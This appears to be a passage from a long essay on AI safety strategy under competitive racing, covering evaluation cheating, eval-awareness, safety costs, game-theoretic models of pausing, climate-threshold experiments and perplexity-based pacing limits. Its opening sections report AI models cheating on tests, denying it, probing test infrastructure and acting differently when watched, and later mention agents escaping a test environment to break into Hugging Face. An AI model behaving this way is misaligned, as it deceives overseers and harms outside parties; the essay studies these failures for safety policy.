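The results also depend on how closely auditors look. Earlier audits of cybersecurity tests found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs and 3.4 percent of successful runs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) checked each run individually and found cheating in 37.1 percent of the successful ones. Asking the models whether they cheated doesn't solve the problem. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models in July 2026, all of them cheated and most would not admit it.

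Newer models also increasingly recognise that they are in a test, and may behave differently because of it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests, which made them look less safe than they were. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference to its performance, but telling it what the test was for did, and the correct purpose and an incorrect one shifted performance in opposite directions. If later models become better at guessing what testers are looking for, the same tests could start to make them look safer than they are.

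Despite these faults, the tests let a developer find out within days whether a change has made cheating less common. Nobody has a comparable measure of progress towards a near-best future. F depends on a ranking of all possible futures, and people disagree deeply about that ranking. Researchers could count the major treaties that have expiry dates, check how much of the world's computing power one company controls, or test whether a model would help plan a coup. These measures would show whether people had taken a seemingly helpful step, but not whether the future would be better for it.

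Nobody can measure S directly either, and a cheating rate isn't a probability of catastrophe. Survival work still has the advantage that people with very different values agree on what many of its failures look like. Almost everyone would object to an agent that secretly deletes a colleague's files, but they would not all agree on whether a model's answer to a hard moral question was an improvement.

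Work on the worst outcomes shares some of the difficulty of work on F. Baumann wants AI systems that can detect suffering, and points to one that researchers at Cambridge designed to assess pain in sheep. A sheep has a face and a nervous system like those of other animals known to feel pain, but testers have no such guide for a computer program.

### What each precaution costs

A developer in a race will also ask how much each measure would slow it down. An instruction not to cheat takes almost no time to add, so Kouremetis's experiment is a useful test of what a quick precaution can do. The experiment had 22 models attempt 23 tasks under three conditions: no warning, a short instruction to solve the task legitimately, and a detailed list of forbidden behaviour with a threat of automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 percent with no warning to 8.5 percent with the strictest warning.

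Kouremetis found that eight models still cheated successfully under the strictest warning, and that some cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. Four models cheated more when warned, but these increases may be due to chance, because the 1,518 runs included only one attempt per model, task and condition. Warnings are easy to add, but they clearly didn't make the models safe. Cutting failures by three quarters is very useful when each failure causes a small loss, but far less useful when a single failure could be fatal.

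Gloor designed some fail-safe measures with reluctant developers in mind. A dummy goal should be easy to program but hard enough to pursue that researchers can use it to track their system's progress, which would give them a reason to adopt it even if they thought a sudden leap in capability very unlikely. Backup goals require more work and more agreement about values. Gloor expects them to appeal mainly to teams that already take the risks seriously, and finds it harder to see how to persuade careless teams to adopt any safety net. Gloor also warns that fail-safe research must not speed up the development of AI.

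Measures that aim at a near-best future vary just as much in how heavily they burden developers. Delaying AGI so that people can deliberate would be an extremely heavy burden. Some of the proposals in *Beyond Existential Risk* would place almost no burden on developers today, including a temporary ban on claiming resources in space and clauses that force governments to renew major treaties on digital rights. A low safety tax is therefore a reason to favour particular measures within each aim, rather than one aim over the other.

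### Whether the effects last

Extinction is permanent, so preventing it can make a difference for billions of years. Other changes might not last. A good law can lapse, a dictatorship can fall, and a change in moral attitudes can reverse. According to the view that MacAskill and Assadi call "persistence skepticism", the effects of everything except the extinction of human-originated civilisation will eventually disappear, even those of world wars and global dictatorships. If so, work to improve the future in ways other than preventing extinction makes little difference in the long term.

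This view would also undermine much of the usual case for working on survival. MacAskill and Assadi point out that AI systems that replaced humanity would still be a civilisation of human origin, so a consistent persistence skeptic would have little long-term reason to work on AI alignment. Someone who thinks an AI takeover would permanently ruin the future already accepts that something other than extinction can have lasting effects.

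MacAskill and Assadi reply that lock-in, through AGI-enforced institutions or the settlement of space, may well happen this century and is at least as likely as extinction. If it does happen, a change made today would need to last only until lock-in.

This reply doesn't require much confidence about any one project. Suppose a project would raise F by one percentage point if its effect lasted until lock-in, and would otherwise achieve nothing. On the starting figures, the project is worth more than raising S by one point if its effect has more than a one-in-eight chance of lasting. If that chance is 20 percent, the project is worth 1.6 times as much as the extra point of S.

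A race brings lock-in closer, so a good change has less time to fade before then, but it also makes particular systems obsolete sooner. If a developer trains good judgement into one model and replaces that model six months later, the work lasts only if the developer reuses the training data or methods for the new model. Changes to institutions may last longer, though governments under competitive pressure can discard them too.

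Work on the worst outcomes has the same problem, since most of the suffering would happen in a distant and unfamiliar world. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* suggests partly addressing this by targeting near-term factors that could become locked in. The goals of the first very powerful AI systems are an obvious example, because an agent tends to keep pursuing its goals as its surroundings change. This reasoning supports work on AI goals whether the aim is to prevent suffering or to reach a near-best future.

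### Why prevention may not be the better investment

The worst outcomes may be so unlikely that work on them achieves little. Sotala and Gloor, however, argue that s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) are comparable to extinction in both severity and probability. No past cases exist from which to estimate either probability, so their claim about probability relies on scenarios of how such futures might arise. Even a likely disaster is a poor priority if nobody knows which action today would prevent it.

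Rare failures are also hard to test for. If a system passes n independent tests without failing, a tester can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n. To show that it fails less than once in a million tasks, testers would need about three million clean runs. If the system then carried out a billion tasks, that evidence would still allow for nearly a thousand failures. Testers can reduce the number of runs they need by searching for situations likely to cause trouble, but if they find nothing, they may just have looked in the wrong places.

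Survival work also has more support from people who don't care about the distant future. Companies want agents that follow instructions, and governments don't want to lose control of their weapons, so developers will do some of this work without help from a foundation. Few customers ask for treaties on digital minds or for an AI that reasons well about ethics, so a funder might find easier opportunities there for the first million dollars. But Gloor argues that fail-safe work is neglected too, so neglect is a reason to support both the attempt to avoid the worst outcomes and the attempt to reach the best ones. The cheating results also suggest that we can't assume other people will make AI safe enough.

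Some work on F is concrete enough to begin within a year. Developers already influence how models respond to moral questions, whether or not they intend to. They could train a model on unfamiliar ethical problems before it has to handle them in high-stakes situations. They could also train it to recognize when an answer depends more on intuition than on evidence, and to refer those questions to people. Researchers could then test whether the model considers objections, admits uncertainty and gives consistent answers to equivalent cases. Millions of people may rely on such models for advice, so even a small improvement could affect how a society thinks before it makes permanent decisions.

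Good scores on such tests might show only that a model had learned what its examiners wanted to hear. Detailed training in human values also raises the risk of a near miss. Teaching a model to be honest, admit doubt and leave major decisions to people avoids much of that danger, because it doesn't require a complete account of what is good. It also helps with survival, since an honest model is easier to supervise. In a race, this more modest training looks more promising than trying to build an AI that pursues the best possible future by itself.

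### What a hurried developer would still do

A hurried developer is most likely to keep the safety measures that improve its product or protect the company. Customers don't want to pay for an agent that deletes the wrong file, so reducing cheating may have a negative safety tax, meaning that it makes the product more competitive. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes running models in isolated environments during research, monitoring them inside the company, guarding against misuse after release, and disclosing incidents. Each of these measures also helps the company keep control of its systems, avoid liability or retain customers' trust.

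A developer under time pressure would probably also adopt measures that fit into work it already does. It already has to write instructions for its agents, choose goals for its test systems and shape its models' character, so doing these more safely may take only a few extra days. Testers can also add tripwires to existing evaluations. But a developer that trains a model's character mainly to please customers may make the model agreeable rather than wise.

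Under time pressure, a developer is most likely to drop measures that require it to wait or that almost entirely benefit others, such as long periods of testing, public deliberation before irreversible decisions, and protections for digital minds. It is also unlikely to use backup goals and suffering detectors in their present form, because nobody has yet made them work reliably. Researchers outside the race could develop and test these tools now, so that a developer would need days rather than months to add them. Precautions that depend on waiting can't be shortened this way, and a developer will rarely accept them unless it already has a comfortable lead or its rivals have to wait as well.

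## When rivals hold back to avoid a shared disaster

A developer that won't wait alone may still wait if its rivals do, and fear of the same disaster gives them all a reason to. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange. A chief executive risks little by making such remarks, but they express a different attitude from the one Karnofsky attributes to much of the industry. Whether that attitude leads to restraint depends on how much rivals can see of each other's work, how much each gains by being ahead, and whether they agree on where the danger begins.

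### Agreeing on what to avoid

*Why Nations Cooperate* (Stein, 1990) describes two problems that lead self-interested states to make rules together. In a dilemma of common interests, states want a particular outcome but can't reach it by acting separately. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard case. After the Second World War, for example, countries wanted open trade, but each could gain by raising its own barriers while the others kept theirs low. In a dilemma of common aversions, states want to avoid a particular outcome but may disagree about what should happen instead.

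Stein illustrates common aversion with two cars that reach a crossing at the same time. Neither driver wants to crash or wait forever, and each would rather go first. A rule that Cadillacs go before Volkswagens would always favour the same drivers, while a rule that the car on the right goes first would favour each driver some of the time. A driver who ignores either rule risks an immediate crash, so Stein's earlier article *Coordination and collaboration* (1982) calls such rules self-enforcing. An agreement that resolves a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, needs monitoring because a party can gain by cheating while the others keep their word.

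The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1960 about the possibility of mutual restraint between enemies. Fudenberg and Koh cite him for the point that rivalry can produce such restraint when both sides have an interest in avoiding a bad outcome.

Two states racing to build advanced AI may disagree completely about the best future, since each wants its own values and institutions to shape it. Suppose each values its own safe victory at 1, its rival's at 0.3 and extinction at 0. They won't easily agree on a near-best outcome, because each would lose 0.7 by accepting the other's. But if each has an even chance of winning, cutting the risk of extinction from 20 to 10 percent raises the expected value for both from 0.52 to 0.585. This shared gain is an advantage of aiming at survival when rivals negotiate.

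Rivals who want to avoid a shared disaster may still disagree about the terms of a pause. A pause that froze both sides' capabilities would preserve the leader's advantage, while one that let the laggard catch up would remove it. If both sides prefer either arrangement to disaster, they are like two drivers at a crossing who each want to go first but would rather yield than collide.

A shared aversion to disaster doesn't guarantee restraint, however. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. An AI race would resemble chicken if one reckless project were fairly safe but two were likely to end in disaster, because each side would then want to race while the other held back. Stein points out that a compromise where both drivers swerve is not self-enforcing, so each needs assurance that the other will keep to it.

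Each state fears permanent rule by its rival but may not mind ruling permanently itself. A mutual promise not to seize power is therefore more like a prisoner's dilemma than the crossing, and it needs monitoring. Many agreements that would protect the quality of the future are like this.

### A race against a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, from September 2026, shows when profit-seeking firms would hold back without a government telling them to. Each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. Safety research raises a safety threshold at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can strike at any moment, and the hazard rate either stays the same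 or grows the further that firm's capability exceeds the threshold.

Disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms care about nothing else, so the results don't depend on their having a conscience. Before a disaster, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at a rate of

e^(αA − βB).

Here α is how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β is how much it loses from its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

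The hazard may rise during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety threshold equally valuable. They then find two cutoffs.

Profits grow at the rate α − β when both firms race and at g(α − β) when both keep pace with safety. The difference, (1 − g)(α − β), is the growth the firms jointly give up by pacing, and it is the lower cutoff for the effective hazard. If the hazard is below this cutoff, the firms would rather take the risk, and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium.

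The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, applies to a leader whose rival will never slow down. This leader loses (1 − g)α in growth by slowing to the speed of safety, since only its own progress changes. If the effective hazard is above the cutoff, even this leader gains by slowing for a while, so universal racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

In this example, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. If two firms start level with the safety threshold and pace forever, each gets 1/2.5, or 0.4, for every unit of initial profit. If they race instead, each gets 1/(2 + h), where h is the effective hazard. Fudenberg and Koh work through the case of h = 0.9, and the same formulas give the other rows below. The fourth column is for a firm that is level with the safety threshold and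 0.1 ahead of its rival. This firm slows to the speed of safety until its rival catches up, and then both race.

| Effective hazard | Both race | Both pace | Leader slows alone, then races | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.400 | 0.379 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.340 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | 0.322 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 0.9, each firm would be 16 percent better off if both paced, but a leader that slows alone does worse than if it had kept racing. It gets a short period of safety, then faces the same dangerous race without its lead. If the rival starts pacing after it catches up, the leader's payoff is 0.370, more than it would get from racing. Whether the leader benefits from slowing down therefore depends on what the rival does next, and a firm can't bring about mutual pacing just by going first.

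In the middle range, each firm can deter the other from speeding up by threatening to race forever if it does. The threat is believable because racing is itself an equilibrium in that range. Above the upper cutoff, both firms hold back without any threat.

Faster safety research makes systems safer and reduces what developers give up by holding back. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold, raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the cutoffs to 0.25 and 0.5, leaving pacing as the only equilibrium. But in versions of the model where the hazard rises in proportion to the gap, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research moves almost as fast as capabilities.

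The firms also need to pause before their capabilities get too far ahead of safety. Existing systems remain dangerous during a pause, and when g is 1/2, each unit of excess capability takes two units of time to make safe. If the gap between capability and safety is too large, even firms that are level with each other would rather keep racing than wait.

### Hidden systems and late news

Pacing depends on seeing what a rival is doing, but AI companies often use new systems internally before the public sees them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between building a system and deploying it. The rival can't see the system during this lag, and the system produces neither profits nor danger.

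Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 and the other numbers are as before. A firm that keeps pace gets 0.4. By their formula, a firm that secretly races gets 0.345 if its rival notices immediately and 0.417 if its rival never notices. Cheating is the better choice if the rival takes longer than about 0.61 units of time to notice, which is long enough for the cheat to raise its profits about 84 percent above what they would have been with pacing. At hazards above the upper cutoff, firms do better to keep pace however long detection takes, because racing is too risky even if the rival never notices.

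Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps to an outside evaluator. The assumption that undeployed systems are harmless makes secrecy look less dangerous than it is. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test environment.

*Racing to Ruin*, their model from two months earlier, assumes that a firm that stops can never restart. Danger comes only from advancing the frontier, so it ends when both firms stop. Each firm compares the risk of disaster with the profit growth it could get by continuing while its rival stands still. If another month of development would permanently raise its profits by 3 percent and carry a 2 percent chance of disaster, the firm continues. Once the profit gain has fallen to 2 percent and the risk has risen to 3 percent, it would rather stop, provided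 its rival stops too.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the added danger outweighs the added profit. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. In the pacing model, by contrast, racing can continue even when everyone sees everything. This is probably largely because a rival that has stopped for good is no longer a threat, while one that has only paused may start again. A pause should therefore reassure rivals more if it is hard to undo.

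Slow monitoring can destroy this restraint. If news of a stop takes too long to arrive, endless racing becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. Distrust does similar damage. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm suspects its rival of being a type that will never stop, whatever the danger. In a version where stopping together is best from the outset, they find three ranges of trust:

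- With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- With intermediate trust, immediate stopping and endless racing are both equilibria.
- With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

Faster monitoring can also backfire when rivals have an intermediate level of trust in each other. A firm then loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so neither wants to stop first. Immediate stopping becomes an equilibrium again only when monitoring is faster still.

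### When a moratorium serves a state's own interests

Roussel and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every economically important field. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. There is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if it paused. A state that pauses while its rival races is less likely to win but still can.

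A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C, where W is the first-mover advantage. Because C can be any size, a state can hate losing and still consider extinction far worse, which the most hostile teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model do not.

The appendix gives two thresholds. A state pauses alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1,

and it pauses even against a racing rival if

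C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1.

Here s is the chance that a racer's system is safe, 0.85, and L is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. B measures how much racing improves the odds. It equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ represents uncertainty about the technology. For two evenly matched states, the formulas give these values of C:

| Conditions | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
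|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30 percent, low uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, the states race if C is below 1.6 and pause if it is above 8.9. Between those figures, each does whatever it expects the other to do. Roussel and colleagues call this the "Trust" world. Uncertainty about the technology makes a pause more attractive because cutting corners then does less to secure victory.

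Unequal states can end up in a fourth situation, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, and the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both make the same choice. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, because it is likely to win anyway and has a lot to lose from a catastrophe. The laggard races because its only good chance of winning comes when the leader is cautious. A cautious leader may therefore need a way to make restraint worthwhile for the laggard.

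A threshold of 1.6 seems low for a government that takes extinction seriously. It means only that the gap between a safe loss and catastrophe is 1.6 times the gap between victory and a safe loss. But the decision depends on what leaders believe, and the evidence that their fears are growing is weaker than the mathematics. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed in 2023, and the government AI safety institutes that followed. A state can sign a declaration or open an institute without giving up any of its lead. Two of the paper's seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for such a moratorium.

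The model is also limited in that each state chooses only once and the calculations leave out the problem of verifying a pause. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would shrink the range in which a moratorium is rational.

### Why danger restrains rivals in some models and not in others

In Tan's preemption model, the prospect of a larger disaster does not deter a state from deploying AGI first. In the models of pacing and of a moratorium it does, because those models rest on different assumptions.

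| Assumption | Tan | Fudenberg and Koh on pacing | Roussel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens if one side holds back | Its rival deploys immediately | Its rival may slow down too | Its rival may pause or race |
| Kind of decision | One irreversible deployment | Speeds that can change at any time | One choice to pause or race |
| Effect of one side's caution on the danger | None, since the rival's system is equally risky | Lower if that side is ahead, but unchanged if it is level with a racing rival | Lower if the cautious side wins |
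| Who gains from the technology | Almost entirely the winner | Both sides, and especially the leader | Anything from equal benefits to winner-takes-all |
| Who suffers in a disaster | Both sides equally | Both lose all future profits | Both sides equally |

All three models include a disaster that hits both sides, so a shared loss can't explain why they disagree. The size of the prize can't explain it either. In Tan's full formula, a state deploys once the value of AGI exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), where I is the cost of deployment, π is the chance that the system is safe, and S is the loser's share of the prize. With I = 10 and π = 0.8, raising S from 0 to 0.4 raises this threshold from 12.5 to 62.5. A larger share for the loser makes states more patient, but the formula still doesn't include the size of the disaster.

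The most important factor is whether a state's restraint lowers the danger. The cancellation that Tan describes also occurs in the pacing model. If two firms are level and one is certain to keep racing, the other would face the same hazard and earn less by slowing down, because the frontier would not change. The danger gives a firm reason to slow down if it is ahead, since its own speed sets the frontier, or if its rival will respond to its restraint.

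The models therefore suit different stages of a race. Tan's model fits the last days before deployment, when each side believes the other is about to act and has no time to find out. *Racing to Ruin* reaches a similarly bleak result when monitoring is slow or trust is low. The pacing and moratorium models fit an earlier stage, when each side still has time to notice and respond to what the other does. A government may start a race by assuming too soon that its rival will never wait.

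### Thresholds that players can and can't see

Unlike real developers, both firms in the pacing model always know where the safety threshold is. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg have used laboratory games based on climate negotiations to test how much this kind of knowledge matters.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg had 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, play a game in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Each chip contributed paid every member €0.05. If the group contributed too few, each member lost about €15 from a separate fund. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding. They didn't know that the game represented climate change.

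Barrett and Dannenberg varied whether the students knew how many chips the group needed and how much they would lose if it fell short. Ten groups played each version. A spinning wheel determined any unknown figure at the end of the game.

| Chips needed | Loss per player | Groups that avoided disaster | Average chips contributed | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
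| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 | 98% |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 155.5 | 98% |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 | 18% |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 79.9 | 25% |

Groups did no worse when the size of the loss was uncertain, but all 20 groups that faced an uncertain threshold failed to avoid disaster, even though each group could have guaranteed its safety by contributing 200 chips in total. Sixteen of them contributed so little that disaster was certain. For the other four, it was at least 80 percent likely.

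The incentives explain this. If the group needs exactly 150 chips and is about to reach that number, a player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. This is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets €0.05 back. Because the chip is worth €2 to the group but less than its €1 price to the buyer, the uncertain threshold turns a coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

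The theory behind the experiment comes from Barrett, who argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when avoiding a threshold is valuable enough, the danger of crossing it can by itself make countries comply with a treaty. This works only if each country can see that its own failure to comply would push everyone across the threshold.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then measured how much uncertainty is too much. In theory, full contribution is stable if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than

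loss per player ÷ (cost of an expensive chip − its return to the buyer) = 15/0.95 = 15.8 chips.

The results changed sharply on either side of this line. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, a range of 10, four groups out of ten made themselves completely safe, and the other six had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding disaster. When it lay between 140 and 160, a range of 20, no group avoided disaster. The share of players who kept their pledges fell from 80 to 55 percent. (The outcomes for a threshold of exactly 150 and for a range of 100 to 200 were the same as in 2012, so these may be the same groups rather than a fresh test.)

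Governments negotiate repeatedly, however, and may learn more about the danger between rounds. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment in which 240 people played in groups of six over ten rounds. A group that contributed too little lost 90 percent of its remaining money. Some groups knew they needed to contribute $120, while others knew only that the figure was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others learned that it was between $108 and $132.

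Only the narrower range increased cooperation, and it didn't reliably prevent disaster. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that extra measures may be necessary even with good warnings. They also cite earlier evidence that people cooperate more when facing an uncertain threshold for disaster than when facing none.

### What this implies for disagreement about AI risk

AI researchers disagree widely about how dangerous advanced AI is. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, in which 38 to 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The poker-chip games suggest that rivals could cooperate without agreeing on exactly how bad a disaster would be, for example on whether losing control of AI would kill everyone or only cripple their countries.

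Disagreement about where the danger begins is more harmful. If one government thinks the next generation of systems is too dangerous and another thinks the danger is five generations away, an extra year of restraint has no obvious benefit for the second. The experiments suggest that both might endorse an ambitious common goal, pledge less than it requires, and then do less than they pledged. Better evidence about which capabilities are dangerous might fix this, but more warnings that AI could be catastrophic wouldn't.

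The students could see the spinning wheel and knew that every value in the range was equally likely, but in a technology race even the odds are in dispute. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reviews studies of whether groups do worse when they don't know the probabilities of different thresholds. Some find that they do, and others find no significant difference.

When nobody can locate the threshold, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend adding penalties that don't depend on it. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which used trade restrictions to make staying out more costly than joining.

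The comparison with AI has several weaknesses, some of which make cooperation look harder than it may be in reality. The students stood to lose only about 15 times the price of one of the game's expensive chips. By the 2014 formula, a loss of €95 would have made full contribution stable even when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Extinction is surely a greater loss relative to what leaders would give up by pausing, so they might hold back despite great uncertainty if they fully weighed that loss. No laboratory can test this with stakes that large.

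Other differences make the AI case harder. Contributions of chips add up, so generous players can partly make up for a selfish one. The danger from AI may depend on the single most advanced system, in which case restraint by others cannot offset a developer that keeps going. Even when the threshold was known, a single player's broken pledge caused each of the two disasters in 2012.

The students also weren't competing for a lead, since someone who kept their money became richer but gained no power over the others. The players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* did compete for position, and those who fell behind tended to take more risks. But an unsafe player in that game endangered only their own winnings, so there was no shared disaster that might have restrained them. An experiment closer to a technology race would combine a contest for the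 lead with a disaster that strikes everyone.

Chance fixes the threshold in the chip games, but safety research can move the threshold for AI and improve estimates of where it lies. A pause could therefore produce knowledge that makes further restraint easier. But groups that started the game without knowing the threshold did not reliably avoid disaster when warned halfway through, so rivals who wait for clear evidence before cooperating may find it much harder to start.

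## Turning a shared danger into a working agreement

By late 2026, the leaders of several competing AI companies had said publicly that development should slow down. To turn such statements into a working agreement, they would need a stated limit, a measure of how close each company is to it, a way to check the measurements, a penalty for crossing the limit, and legal permission to cooperate. So far, two companies have published a possible measure and promised access to outside evaluators, but nobody has set a limit or a penalty.

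### From asking for tools to asking for limits

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement about the risk that automated AI research will outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing progress, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement had 1,134 signatures in July and 1,386 later. The signers include Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

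The statement probably drew wide support partly because its request is modest. People who disagree about today's danger can still agree that the option to slow down would be useful. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge matters in a coordination game, where each side may want restraint but doubt that the other does. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, added that pacing works only if it is international, and that pacing done badly could make things worse.

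In September, company leaders went further. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk all said within days of one another that AI development needed to slow down. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity. In a long essay, Amodei described three international agreements, starting with the most feasible:

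1. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons.
2. Tests for cybersecurity and biological risks before release, possibly through a global standards body.
3. A speed limit on AI systems that can build improved versions of themselves.

An agreement is harder to reach the more each side has to give up. A government loses almost nothing by promising not to help terrorists make a virus, but a limit on the speed of AI development restricts what countries are racing for. Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, and compared this to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but preserved each side's deterrent. The comparison is not very reassuring, because more missiles added little to the superpowers' security once both could retaliate, while many people in the AI race expect more capability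 to add a great deal.

### A limit without a number

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

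*People must remain in control of the future* (2026) proposes that the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what AI models do. But as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the proposal doesn't specify where that threshold is, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, concluded in a commentary that the proposal was a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

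A company that took the monitoring test seriously might have to stop. OpenAI says that when an agent escaped from a training environment in September, the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, which hurt its competitive position. But without a numerical threshold, each company would judge for itself whether it could still monitor its models, and would benefit from deciding that it could. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, groups that didn't know where the danger began set ambitious goals and then failed to meet them.

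A provisional numerical limit may be better than none. Researchers connected with the AI Futures Project consider a very simple one in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). For at least the next few months, no company would train a model that predicts text better than today's best model. Nobody would have to prove that the next level was dangerous, because the limit would be set at the current level.

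### Perplexity as a yardstick

That limit depends on a measure called perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed as a common standard in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for doing them well. Perplexity measures only the results of pretraining. If a text has N tokens, and the model gave the i-th token a probability of pᵢ before seeing it, then

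perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 25 percent would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss.

Pachocki argues that most AI techniques use intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, so progress in prediction is the best guide to progress in AI. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that this measure has stayed useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

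Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores, although they show competitors more clearly where the company stands. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded with Anthropic's curve. The two sets of scores are hard to compare because perplexity partly depends on the test data and on how a model divides text into tokens (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily solve this by testing every company's models on the same data.

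### Kaplan's objections

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The first is that it ignores reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the dispute, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, using a combined capability score from Anthropic:

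| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz likewise finds little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. OpenAI's pretraining has improved quickly since then, so a limit would probably restrict the company more now than it would have in 2024.

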